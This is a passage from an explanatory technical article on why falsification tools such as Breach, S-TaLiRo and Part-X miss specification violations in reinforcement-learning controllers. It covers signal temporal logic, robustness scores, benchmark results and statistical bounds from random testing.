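# Why testing tools miss specification violations in AI-enabled control systems

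## What is a learned controller, and how does a testing tool look for violations?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls, such as a car with cruise control, a wind turbine or a chemical reactor. The physical process, or a simulation model of it, is called the *plant*, and the software is called the *controller*. Engineers have traditionally built controllers from explicit control laws, which are formulas derived from the physics of the plant. Increasingly, they train a neural network instead, called a *learned controller*.

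Before such a system goes into use, engineers need to find out whether it can violate its requirements. They usually use *falsification*, an automated search in simulation for an input that makes the system violate a precisely written requirement, or *specification*. Researchers developed falsification mostly for traditional controllers, and since 2022 several studies have examined how well it works on learned ones.

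### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control illustrates the method well because its main requirement is easy to picture. One car, which engineers call the ego car, follows a lead car in the same lane. A sensor on the ego car, such as radar, measures the distance to the lead car and the difference in their speeds. According to *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control*, a documentation page from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software Matlab and Simulink, the system has two modes. In speed control, the ego car travels at the speed the driver has set. In spacing control, it keeps a safe distance from the lead car.

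The controller outputs only the ego car's acceleration. The acceleration changes the car's speed, which changes the gap. The sensor measures the new gap and sends the measurement to the controller, which computes the next acceleration. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Because of this loop, a tester can rarely judge one command by itself. Braking slightly late may do no harm at the time, but it leaves a smaller gap for the next command, and a violation may not appear until some seconds later.

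*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the system in which the external input is the lead car's acceleration over time and a run lasts 50 seconds. The hard safety requirement is that the cars stay at least the safe distance apart for the whole run. A tester controls only the lead car and looks for a way to drive it, within permitted limits, that brings the ego car too close.

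### Traditional and learned controllers

A traditional controller computes its output from a rule that an engineer can write down. One such rule, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, adds three terms: one for the present error, one for the accumulated error, and one for where the error appears to be heading. In one of the systems that Song and colleagues collected, a PID controller sets the flow of cooling water in a power plant's steam condenser to hold the pressure at a target value.

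The traditional controller in the cruise control system uses model predictive control (MPC) instead. At each step, it uses new measurements and a simple linear model to predict how both cars will move over a short period, then computes the acceleration that gives the best predicted result. MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System* lists limits on distance, speed and acceleration among the constraints on this calculation.

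A learned controller uses a neural network instead of such a rule. The network takes in measurements and outputs a command, and its weights, the numbers inside it, are set by training. The leading training method for control is *deep reinforcement learning*, which works by trial and error. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which the network receives the state of the plant and outputs a command, and the plant moves to a new state. The training program then computes a *reward*, a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts the network so that its commands earn a larger total reward over time. When training ends, engineers install the network in the loop as the controller.

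For cruise control, Song and colleagues wrote a reward with two parts: a penalty when the gap falls below the safe distance, and a bonus that depends on how close the ego car's speed is to the target. Training maximises the total, so a brief lapse below the safe distance is acceptable if bonuses from the rest of the run outweigh the penalty. A high reward therefore does not imply that the controller meets the safety requirement. The MPC version treats the safe distance as a constraint, but the constraint applies only to the predicted motion, and a lead car can depart from the prediction.

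*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) examines 62 models from Simulink, where engineers build a controller out of connected blocks. Half of the models have traditional controllers and half have AI-enabled ones, 23 of which were produced by deep reinforcement learning. In an electric motor example, a learned block replaces the control law and the surrounding diagram stays the same, so the change can look small. But blocks that enforce limits, such as one that caps the current to a motor, largely disappear from the AI-enabled designs, contrary to what practitioners in a survey expected. Whatever keeps such a controller within its limits is then in the weights, where an engineer cannot simply read it.

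### Writing the requirement down

To search for violations automatically, a program needs the requirement in a form that it can calculate with. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced the language that most falsification studies now use, *Signal Temporal Logic* (STL). A signal is any quantity that varies over time, such as speed, pressure or the gap between two cars. The smallest STL statement is an inequality about signals at one moment, for example "the distance is at least the safe distance". Larger statements join small ones with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators about time:

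- *Always* A: A holds at every moment in the time window.
- *Eventually* A: A holds at one or more moments in the time window.
- A *until* B: B becomes true at some moment in the time window, and A holds up to that moment.

In this notation the cruise control requirement reads

always[0, 50] (distance ≥ safe distance)

where the square brackets give the window in seconds. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a similar example from aviation: at no time may two aircraft be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

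Operators can be nested to express requirements about recovery. Song and colleagues required that whenever the gap falls below 0.2 metres more than the safe distance, it must return to that level within one second. In STL this is an "eventually" with a one-second window inside an "always" with a 50-second window. Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* uses the same kind of nesting for an electrical signal that has to settle after a trigger. The signal's absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300.

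A set of specifications usually needs some "eventually" statements as well as "always" ones, because a controller can meet a safety rule by doing very little. For example, a car that never moved off would keep its distance. Song and colleagues therefore also required the ego car to reach a speed of at least 1 at some point in the run.

Corso and colleagues explain that formal languages are preferred over ordinary prose because they are less ambiguous and a program can quickly evaluate a run against them. The formula then serves as the *test oracle*, the standard for judging whether an observed behaviour is correct, so the verdicts are only as reliable as the formula.

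### The robustness score

A true-or-false verdict alone gives a search little guidance. A run in which the gap between the cars shrinks to just above the safe distance and a run in which they stay 80 metres apart both count as "satisfied". STL formulas therefore also yield a number, the *robustness score*, which is the margin by which a run satisfies the specification. A positive score means that the run satisfies the specification, and a negative score means a violation. Despite its name, the score does not measure how well a controller withstands disturbances. Fainekos and Pappas developed an early form of it for a related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*.

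*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) explains how to compute the score of a long formula from the scores of its parts.

| Statement | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| distance ≥ safe distance, at one moment | distance minus safe distance |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
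| always A, in a window | the smallest score of A in the window |
| eventually A, in a window | the largest score of A in the window |

The score of "A and B" is the minimum of the two parts' scores because the whole fails as soon as either part fails. "Always" is a chain of "and" over all the moments in the window, and "eventually" is a chain of "or". "Until" uses both operations. Each moment in the window gets a value, the smaller of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then. The score of "A until B" is the largest of these values.

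Suppose a simulated cruise-control run has margins to the safe distance of 6.0, 2.5, 0.8 and 1.9 metres at four successive moments. The requirement is an "always", so the score is the minimum, 0.8. The run is safe, and the ego car had at least 0.8 metres to spare at every moment. Suppose another run has margins of 5.0, 1.0 and −0.3 metres. Its score is −0.3, which is a violation despite the 5.0 metres at the start. If the requirement were an "eventually", the score for this second run would be the maximum, 5.0.

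Bartocci and colleagues note that if a run satisfies a formula with a certain score, any run that differs from it by less than that score at every moment also satisfies the formula. In the first example, a run cannot be a violation if each of its four margins differs from the corresponding one in the example by less than 0.8 metres.

Whether a run violates a specification can depend on the time window alone. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car with an automatic transmission whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. With full throttle for roughly the first third of a 50-second run and none later, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and the score is about +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, but the specification no longer applies. With full throttle throughout,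 the speed reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second and the score is about −0.21. This input is a *counterexample*, an input whose run violates the specification.

### The falsification loop

Once every run has a score, looking for a violation is a minimisation problem in which the tool searches for the input with the lowest score. An input signal has a value at every instant, too many to search directly, so tools first reduce it to a few numbers. In the transmission example, seven values describe the throttle and three describe the brake. The values are evenly spaced over the 50 seconds, and the tool fills in the signal between them. A candidate test is then a list of ten numbers. For cruise control, the list would hold the lead car's acceleration at chosen moments.

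The search then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose an input signal, at first at random within the permitted range.
2. Simulate the closed loop with that input and record the outputs.
3. Compute the robustness score of the run.
4. If the score is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, use the scores so far to propose a new input and go back to step 2, unless the simulation budget has run out.

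Suppose the lead car slows down gently in the first simulation, and this produces the run that scored 0.8. The tool might next try a sharper slowdown. If that produces the run that scored −0.3, the search ends, and the engineer has the exact input that reproduces the failure.

The *simulation budget* is the maximum number of simulations that one search may use. Song and colleagues set it at 300. The first input and most later proposals are partly random, so two searches with the same tool on the same system can end differently. Researchers therefore repeat the search and report the *falsification rate*, the share of searches that find a counterexample within the budget. A tool that succeeds in 18 of 30 searches has a falsification rate of 60 per cent. The rate depends on the tool, the controller, the specification and the budget.

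Two Matlab toolboxes, Breach and S-TaLiRo, are the established implementations of this loop. *BreachFlows* (Donzé, 2020) reports that Breach is used at universities and in industry, particularly by car makers. S-TaLiRo has a similar structure, in which a sampler generates an input, Simulink runs it, and an analyser computes the score and returns it to the sampler (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, *S-TaLiRo*). If time runs out without a violation, the user receives the run with the lowest score, which may show where to look next.

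Both toolboxes can use different optimisation algorithms for step 5. Song and colleagues ran S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing and Breach with CMA-ES, among other choices. *Simulated annealing* makes a random change to the current input and keeps the change if it lowers the score, or occasionally if it does not. *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best of them (Hansen, 2016, *The CMA Evolution Strategy*).

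Both methods have to deal with local minima, which are inputs that score lower than all their neighbours but not lowest overall. Simulated annealing does this by sometimes accepting a worse input. In Shi and colleagues' version, the probability of accepting a rise of Δ in the score is e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. A rise of 0.5 has a 61 per cent chance of acceptance at a temperature of 1, but a chance below 1 per cent at a temperature of 0.1. The method can therefore climb out of a local minimum early in the search, and it rarely accepts worse inputs later.

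### What the tool has access to

Corso and colleagues sort testing methods by the information they use. *White-box testing* uses the system's internals, *black-box testing* uses only inputs and outputs, and *grey-box testing* lies between the two. Falsification is usually black-box testing. For cruise control, the input is the lead car's acceleration, and the outputs are the resulting speeds and positions. The optimisation algorithm works with even less information, because each 50-second run is reduced to a single score. The search doesn't use the network's weights or the activity inside the network as it computes each command.

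A tool that needs only inputs and outputs works unchanged on a PID controller, an MPC controller or a neural network. Engineers who replace a control law with a learned block can therefore keep their specifications and test scripts.

A proof that no input causes a violation would be better than any search, but it is infeasible for most systems of this kind. According to Bartocci and colleagues, proving that a system satisfies an STL formula is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, so no algorithm can settle every case. Checking one finished run, however, takes time proportional to the run's length. Corso and colleagues add that formal verification scales poorly because it has to consider every possible execution. Analyzing the weights can establish properties of small networks, but they judged networks with millions of parameters generally too large for this.

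Trying every input is also impractical. Even if each of the ten numbers in the transmission example could take only ten values, there would be ten billion input signals to simulate. Under a budget like that of Song and colleagues, a falsification tool tries at most a few hundred, and it needs to find only one with a negative score.

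## How often do established tools miss violations in learned controllers?

The claim that falsification works poorly on learned controllers comes from a 2022 benchmark by Song and colleagues. They took nine systems with openly available Simulink models, trained neural networks to replace each system's traditional controller, and ran the same searches on both versions. They concluded that existing tools are not effective enough for learned controllers, but their results only partly support this.

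### The 2022 benchmark

Three of the nine systems assist drivers: adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking. The other six are the fuel control of a car engine, a wind turbine, a steam condenser, a water tank, a chemical reactor and a rocket that has to land on a target. The benchmark has nine traditional controllers and 23 learned ones, with several learned controllers for most systems. The learned controllers of one system differ in the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train them. The algorithms are DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its successor TD3 (twin-delayed DDPG), PPO (proximal policy optimization), A2C (actor-critic) and SAC (soft actor-critic).

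The goal of each search was to violate the system's hard safety requirement, which is an "always" statement. For fuel control, the air-to-fuel ratio must stay within 20 per cent of its reference value for 30 seconds.

Song and colleagues used two search algorithms from each toolbox. The two from Breach were CMA-ES and Global Nelder-Mead, which moves a small group of candidate inputs toward lower scores by repeatedly replacing the worst one, and restarts from new places. The two from S-TaLiRo were simulated annealing and SOAR (stochastic optimization with adaptive restart), which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next input. According to the project's results page, *RQ2: Effectiveness of Falsification*, each algorithm ran 30 times on each controller, with at most 300 simulations per run.

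A controller counts as *falsifiable* in this benchmark if at least one of the four algorithms found a counterexample. If one algorithm finds a counterexample and another fails in all 30 runs, the second has certainly missed a violation. If all four fail, there may have been no violation to find.

The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30 for some of the controllers.

| Controller | Global Nelder-Mead (Breach) | CMA-ES (Breach) | Simulated annealing (S-TaLiRo) | SOAR (S-TaLiRo) |
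|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel, learned (PPO) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, learned (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Cruise, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise, learned (SAC) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cruise, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, learned (PPO) | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, traditional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| Wind turbine, traditional | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
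| Reactor, learned (all three) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reactor, traditional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The clearest miss is on the learned fuel controller in the first row. Global Nelder-Mead found a violation in every run, after about seven simulations on average. Simulated annealing and SOAR each ran 9,000 simulations over 30 runs and found none. CMA-ES succeeded in ten runs, after 29 simulations on average. Its other 20 runs used all 300 simulations, so they were probably stuck rather than short of time. The toolboxes differ almost as much on the TD3 cruise controller.

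Chance can't explain differences this large, though it could explain some of the smaller ones. An algorithm that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. On the DDPG cruise controller, which is not in the table, the four algorithms succeeded in 1, 0, 1 and 0 runs. These results don't show which algorithm is better.

The pattern is reversed for the traditional fuel controller, where both Breach algorithms failed in all 30 runs and the S-TaLiRo algorithms succeeded in 9 and 11. In the traditional wind turbine controller, CMA-ES also missed the violation that Global Nelder-Mead and SOAR found every time. So tools miss violations in traditional controllers too, sometimes in every run.

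The same reversal appears in some hybrid controllers that Song and colleagues built by combining a traditional controller with a learned one. One hybrid fuel controller picks one of the two controllers' commands at random every second. The two Breach algorithms found violations in 29 and 30 runs, and the two S-TaLiRo algorithms found none. A hybrid reactor controller instead switches between its two parts by a designed rule. The Breach algorithms found violations in 3 runs and 1 run, and the S-TaLiRo algorithms in 10 and 11.

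### Are learned controllers harder to break?

Across the whole benchmark, the searches succeeded in 31 per cent of runs on learned controllers and 60 per cent of runs on traditional ones. The gap is large, but many of the controllers included in these figures can't be used to judge how well a search works.

For 12 of the 23 learned controllers, and for the traditional parking controller, no algorithm found a violation. Some of these controllers may have had no violations. In their paper, Song and colleagues interpret failed searches as evidence that falsification is ineffective, but on the project's results page they interpret the 360 failed searches on the learned reactor controllers as, to some extent, evidence that those controllers perform well.

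At the other extreme, both learned parking controllers, the learned rocket controller and the traditional condenser controller failed on the first simulation in every run. These runs needed no search, because the random starting input was already a counterexample.

That leaves eight learned and seven traditional controllers on which the algorithms had real work to do and at least one of them succeeded. On these, the searches succeeded in 50 per cent of runs for learned controllers and 63 per cent for traditional ones. The remaining gap comes entirely from one toolbox:

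| Toolbox | Successful runs, learned controllers | Successful runs, traditional controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 63% | 62% |
| S-TaLiRo | 38% | 64% |

Tests with Breach alone would have shown no difference between learned and traditional controllers, while tests with S-TaLiRo alone would have shown a large one.

These percentages come from few systems. The eight learned controllers are for cruise control, fuel control and lane keeping. On lane keeping, all four algorithms succeeded nearly every time, so the S-TaLiRo gap comes entirely from the five controllers in the other two systems. The selection also leaves out any controller whose violations all four algorithms missed. If many of the 12 learned controllers with no detected violations do have violations, learned controllers are harder to test than the table indicates.

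The searches may have missed violations in the learned wind turbine controllers. Song and colleagues first ran 100 random simulations on each controller, and the two learned wind turbine controllers did worse on hard safety than the traditional one. Yet 240 searches on those two controllers found no violation. Their account is not entirely consistent, however. They write that they searched only systems that had passed all the random simulations, which is hard to reconcile with the four controllers that failed at once.

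In lane keeping, the PPO and A2C controllers were easier to break than the traditional one. Global Nelder-Mead needed an average of 75 simulations to find a violation in the traditional controller, compared with 11 for PPO and 5 for A2C. The DDPG controller was the only one in which it found no violation.

### S-TaLiRo on eight requirements

The study closest to a repeat of this experiment also reports that learned controllers are harder to falsify. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) ran S-TaLiRo on three models from Song and colleagues' benchmark: fuel control, the wind turbine and the steam condenser. They used simulated annealing, again with 30 runs and up to 300 simulations a run. The learned controllers in the main experiment were all trained with DDPG.

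They replaced each system's single safety requirement with requirements from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for testing and verification tools. There are eight in total: three for fuel control, four for the wind turbine and one for the condenser. Some are far stricter than the 2022 versions. For example, the fuel ratio has to stay within 0.8 or 0.7 per cent of its reference value instead of 20 per cent.

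For the traditional controllers, S-TaLiRo found violations in an average of 26.25 out of 30 runs and found violations of seven of the eight requirements. For the learned controllers, it found violations in an average of 18.25 runs and of five requirements. A table in the same paper, which lists results by training algorithm, instead gives eight requirements for the traditional controllers and six for the learned ones, so the difference is two either way.

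The gap between the averages comes mostly from S-TaLiRo breaking five requirements instead of seven. An average of 26.25 successful runs over eight requirements makes 210 in total. That is the most that seven requirements with 30 runs each allow, so S-TaLiRo must have broken each of the seven in every run. For the learned controllers, an average of 18.25 makes 146 successful runs, four short of the maximum for five requirements. All four misses were on the DDPG condenser controller, which S-TaLiRo broke in 26 of 30 runs.

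For the requirements where S-TaLiRo found any violation by a learned controller, it found one in 97 per cent of runs. Almost all of the difference between 26.25 and 18.25 comes from two requirements for which it found violations by the traditional controllers but never by the learned ones. The learned controllers may violate these two requirements in ways that simulated annealing can't find, or they may meet them. Yusuf and Gaaloul ran no other search algorithm that could have found violations S-TaLiRo missed.

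In the 2022 benchmark, simulated annealing found violations in all eight of the falsifiable traditional controllers but only eight of the 11 falsifiable learned ones. Breach's Global Nelder-Mead found violations in all 11 learned controllers and seven of the eight traditional ones. Testing with simulated annealing alone is therefore likely to make learned controllers look harder to falsify than testing with Breach would.

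Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute the gap to the complexity that a learned controller adds. They counted the blocks and connections in the Simulink models of eight systems and found that the learned version was larger in six. But this measure of size doesn't predict the search results well. The learned reactor model is smaller than the traditional one (291 blocks against 350), yet no algorithm found a violation in a learned reactor controller in 2022. The learned parking controllers failed immediately, although their model is much larger than the traditional one (458 blocks against 260). The block count also leaves out the network's weights.

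### The steam condenser

In the 2025 study, S-TaLiRo took 0.2 seconds on average to find a violation in the traditional condenser controller and 73.9 seconds in the learned ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul present this as a sign that the tool is less effective on learned controllers.

The earlier benchmark suggests a simpler explanation. All 120 of its searches on the traditional condenser controller found a violation in the first simulation, after 0.2 or 0.3 seconds. Song and colleagues explain that this PID controller makes the pressure oscillate and briefly exceed the permitted limit. Any tool that can run one simulation and score it would find the violation just as fast, so these times reflect the controller's poor performance and are not a useful baseline for judging a search.

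It is better to count simulations than seconds in such comparisons, because the time each simulation takes depends on the controller. In the lane keeping system, the traditional controller solves an optimisation problem at every step. Global Nelder-Mead's searches took about 8 seconds per simulation with that controller and about 1 second with the PPO controller.

The results for the learned condenser controllers are more informative, because the two studies disagree about them completely. Song and colleagues tested controllers trained with DDPG, PPO and A2C, and none of their 360 searches found a violation. Yusuf and Gaaloul found violations in most runs for all four of their training algorithms:

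| Training algorithm | Successful runs out of 30 | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 29 | 70.2 |
| DDPG | 26 | 59.4 |
| TD3 | 25 | 80.4 |
| PPO | 24 | 85.6 |

Both studies ran simulated annealing in S-TaLiRo on the DDPG controller 30 times with the same budget. One study found no violations, and the other found violations in 26 runs.

The requirement changed between 2022 and 2025. Both versions apply to the last five seconds of a 35-second run. In 2022 the pressure could be up to 0.5 above or below its target, a band one unit wide. In 2025 it had to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. If the target lies in the middle of that narrower band, a controller that settles 0.3 away from it satisfies the 2022 requirement but violates the 2025 one. Differences in the trained networks or the permitted inputs may also have contributed, but the stricter requirement alone could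 explain why a controller that had seemed impossible to break then failed in most searches.

A falsification rate for a learned controller therefore means little without the exact requirement that was tested. The 2022 condenser result is weak evidence that tools miss violations, since the learned controllers may well have met the looser requirement. The 2025 result shows that S-TaLiRo can find violations in learned condenser controllers quite reliably when the requirement is strict enough.

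### Robot arms and a levitating magnet

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2023), some of whom helped make the 2022 benchmark, extended that work to robotics in *Towards Building AI-CPS with NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, with a benchmark of eight tasks for a robot arm in a physics simulator. They trained controllers with five reinforcement learning algorithms, but only PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) produced working ones. According to *RQ2: How do AI controllers perform in various robotics manipulation tasks?*, a results page of the project, these controllers completed most tasks in more than 90 per cent of random trials. The lowest success rate was 85 per cent, for the PPO controller that had to put a peg into a hole.

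The searches varied the starting configuration of each task instead of an input signal over time. Zhou and colleagues compared random sampling, the Nelder-Mead method and dual annealing, a relative of simulated annealing, with 30 runs of up to 300 simulations for each controller. Dual annealing found violations even in well-trained controllers and did best overall, although random sampling beat it by a single run on two tasks. Nelder-Mead did badly, probably because it got stuck in local minima.

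In the 2022 benchmark, by contrast, a version of Nelder-Mead was the most successful algorithm on learned controllers. The two versions differ because the one in Breach restarts from new places, so it can escape a local minimum. Still, an engineer who picked an algorithm for the robot arm based on the earlier results would have chosen badly. The robotics benchmark has no traditional controllers, so it can't show whether learned ones are harder to test.

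More recent evidence comes from the competition that supplied the requirements for the 2025 study. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a neural network that moves a levitating magnet to a target position. With the looser of two tolerances for how closely the magnet must settle, the tool ForeSee, which builds on Breach, found a violation in nine of ten runs. ARIsTEO, which builds on S-TaLiRo, and random sampling each found none in ten runs. The limit was 1,500 simulations per run, five times the budget of the 2022 benchmark, so a larger budget does not guarantee that a tool finds a violation.

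Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2022 comparison of learned and traditional controllers at the same scale. Yusuf and Gaaloul's 2026 study of how engineers build controllers includes no new searches. A project description on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, announces a large-scale assessment of falsification methods on AI-enabled systems.

### Choosing an algorithm

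The experiments show that success depends strongly on the pairing of algorithm and system. The same algorithm can find a violation in every run on one controller and in none on another, and a different algorithm can show the reverse. Song and colleagues found that each of their four algorithms found no violations on at least one controller where another algorithm did. They connect this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no optimisation algorithm beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. Neither the theorem nor the benchmark provides a way to predict which algorithm will fail on a given controller.

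The evidence that learned controllers are generally harder to test is much weaker. It depends on which toolbox the researchers used, how strict the requirement was, and how one counts the controllers in which no search found a violation.

A failed search with one algorithm is a reason to try a different one. In the 2022 benchmark, Global Nelder-Mead and simulated annealing between them found violations in all 19 falsifiable controllers, with each algorithm given 30 attempts per controller. On the DDPG cruise controller, each succeeded in only one of its 30 attempts. At that rate, an engineer who ran each algorithm once would have had about a 7 per cent chance of finding the violation.

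## If a search finds nothing, is the controller safe?

A falsification rate of zero can mean either that no permitted input makes the controller violate its requirement or that such inputs exist and the search did not find one. The two cases look the same in a table of results.

In the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, for example, no tool found a violation in the learned steam condenser controller. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tool called FReaK had found one the year before in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and according to Khandait and colleagues the benchmark had not changed. Someone who saw only the 2026 results could easily have concluded that the controller was safe.

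### Counting only the violations that someone has found

The same problem affects the 2022 benchmark. Song and colleagues counted a controller as falsifiable only if at least one of their four algorithms found a violation, so each algorithm may have missed more violations than the benchmark shows.

Simulated annealing missed the violations in three of the 11 learned controllers known to be falsifiable, or 27 per cent. The true share could be much higher. If all 12 learned controllers that no algorithm falsified also have violations, it missed 15 of 23, or 65 per cent. Global Nelder-Mead falsified all 11, but by the same reasoning its share of misses could be anything from 0 to 52 per cent.

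Adding algorithms narrows the range only if they differ enough from the ones already tried. If all the tools in a comparison share a weakness, the count leaves out the controllers that would expose it.

### What random testing can establish

Plain random testing is often slower than a guided search at finding violations, but it allows a precise statement about the violations that may remain undetected. Suppose a tester draws every input independently from a fixed distribution, for example by choosing each of the lead car's accelerations uniformly from the permitted range. Let p be the probability that an input causes a violation. The probability that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)^n.

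The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 tests without a violation,

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 1 per cent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Song and colleagues ran 100 random simulations on each controller before searching, so the bound for a controller that passed them all would be about 3 per cent.

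A violation rate of 1 per cent is not reassuring for a car. A cruise control run in the 2022 benchmark lasts 50 seconds. If real traffic resembled the random tests, one violation per 100 runs would mean one about every 83 minutes of driving.

Rarer violations need far more tests:

| Probability of a violation per test | Chance that 300 tests find one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
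| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

If one in 10,000 randomly drawn inputs causes a violation, 300 random tests will miss every violation about 97% of the time. Running 30,000 tests would take more than eight hours for a single requirement at one second per simulation, which is roughly the speed of the learned lane keeping controller in the 2022 benchmark.

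A controller can violate a requirement even when this upper bound is low, as the car with an automatic transmission shows. Its speed must stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. In the 2026 competition, uniform random sampling found no violation of this requirement in ten runs of 1,500 simulations, according to Khandait and colleagues. With 15,000 passes, the upper bound is about 0.02 per cent. Yet full throttle throughout the run violates the requirement. Random sampling seldom produces such an input because several throttle values must be high at the same time. If four of them each had to fall in the top tenth of the range, only one draw in 10,000 would qualify, even before counting the brake.

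So the bound was probably correct, even though a driver could cause a violation by flooring the accelerator. The probability p is defined over the distribution that the tester chose, and random signals very rarely hold full throttle for 20 seconds, although this is fairly ordinary when a driver joins a motorway.

### Why the bound does not apply to a guided search

The same formula does not apply when a falsification tool runs its budget of 300 simulations and finds nothing, because the formula requires independent draws from one fixed distribution. An optimiser chooses each input based on earlier scores and concentrates on regions where scores have been low. Once a search has settled in a local minimum, another 200 simulations around that minimum add almost nothing to what the tester knows about the rest of the input space.

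In the 2022 benchmark, simulated annealing ran 9,000 simulations on the PPO fuel controller without finding a violation. The formula would give an upper bound of 0.03 per cent for this result. That number would be meaningless, because the inputs were not independent, and Global Nelder-Mead found a violation in the same controller every time.

Runs of a search are independent if each has a fresh random start. Thirty failed runs then support an upper bound on the chance that another run of the same algorithm would find a violation, but they don't limit how many violating inputs exist.

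*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty to the selective sampling that makes falsification fast. Some global search algorithms are proven to reach the lowest score eventually, but only as the number of simulations grows without limit, so the proof guarantees nothing after 300 simulations. A tester who wants both a thorough search and a valid bound can split the simulation budget between the search and independent random tests, and calculate the bound from the random tests alone.

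### Estimating how much of the input space fails

Part-X is an algorithm that searches for violations and also estimates the share of the input space that they fill. Pedrielli and colleagues call this share the *falsification volume*. The lists of numbers that describe the permitted inputs together form a box with one dimension for each number, and Part-X divides this box into regions:

1. Simulate a number of inputs spread across the region. At the start, the region is the whole box.
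2. Fit a Gaussian process to the robustness scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score at untried inputs and gives a margin of error, which is usually wider further from the tested inputs.
3. Run more simulations where the model predicts the best chance of a lower score, and update the model.
4. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores in the region. If even the highest is negative, label the region as violating. If even the lowest is positive, label it as satisfying.
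5. If the region fits neither label, cut it into smaller regions and repeat the process in each.

Part-X keeps sampling regions that already have a label, mostly where a negative score is still possible under the model, and withdraws the label if new results contradict it. It stops when the budget runs out, every region has a label, or the remaining regions are too small to divide. Its estimate is the volume of the violating regions divided by the volume of the whole box.

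Each region has its own model, which helps when the score changes gently in one part of the input space and abruptly in another. A single model would have to use the same rate of change for the whole space.

In the competition results, Part-X found the transmission's speed violation in all ten runs, after about 30 simulations on average. With inputs in the competition's fixed format, it estimated that between 0 and 0.056 per cent of inputs violated the requirement, which is consistent with the 0.02 per cent bound from random sampling. For the neural network that positions a levitating magnet, the estimate under the stricter of two tolerances was 48 to 88 per cent when the input could change smoothly, and 0 to 14 per cent when it consisted of three constant segments. Engineers can use these estimates to judge whether a failure is typical or exceptional, which they cannot tell from a single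 counterexample.

The estimate depends on several assumptions. Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the same input always produces the same output and that the score is at least locally continuous, so small changes to an input usually change the score only slightly. The Gaussian process must also predict well between the tested points. With a limited budget, Part-X can miss a small pocket of violations, as any other search can.

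This appears to have happened in the competition. One benchmark has five cars driving in a line, and the tool controls the throttle and brake of the first. On one requirement, Part-X found no violation and reported an upper bound of zero, but in 2025 FReaK found violations in all ten runs with inputs in the same format. On another requirement for the same cars, Part-X found violations in all ten runs and still reported an upper bound of zero. That bound cannot be right if the score is continuous around those counterexamples, because inputs close enough to them would also violate the requirement and would fill some volume.

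The number of dimensions is a likely reason. The throttle and the brake each have 20 values, so an input is a list of 40 numbers. Halving the box once along each dimension would produce more than a trillion regions, but Part-X had only 2,000 simulations. Its reported bounds are therefore estimates that can fail badly when inputs have many dimensions.

Part-X also reported an upper bound of zero for the version of the learned condenser controller in which FReaK found a violation in every run. The contradiction is less clear here, because the two tools may have searched different sets of signals. Each team could choose how to describe the input signals as a list of numbers, and such a guarantee covers only the signals that the chosen list can represent.

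### Benchmarks with violations built in

Testers could directly measure how often a tool misses violations if they knew beforehand which systems have them. One way to know is to build the system around a violation. The benchmark generator FalBenchGen works roughly this way, and the 2025 competition included five models made with it, SB1 to SB5.

Khandait and colleagues report training each model on input and output signals that satisfy a chosen STL formula. If that formula describes a failure, the training data contain the failure, and a model that learns the data well should reproduce it. The five models use recurrent neural networks, which retain information from earlier inputs, and LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, a common design for such networks.

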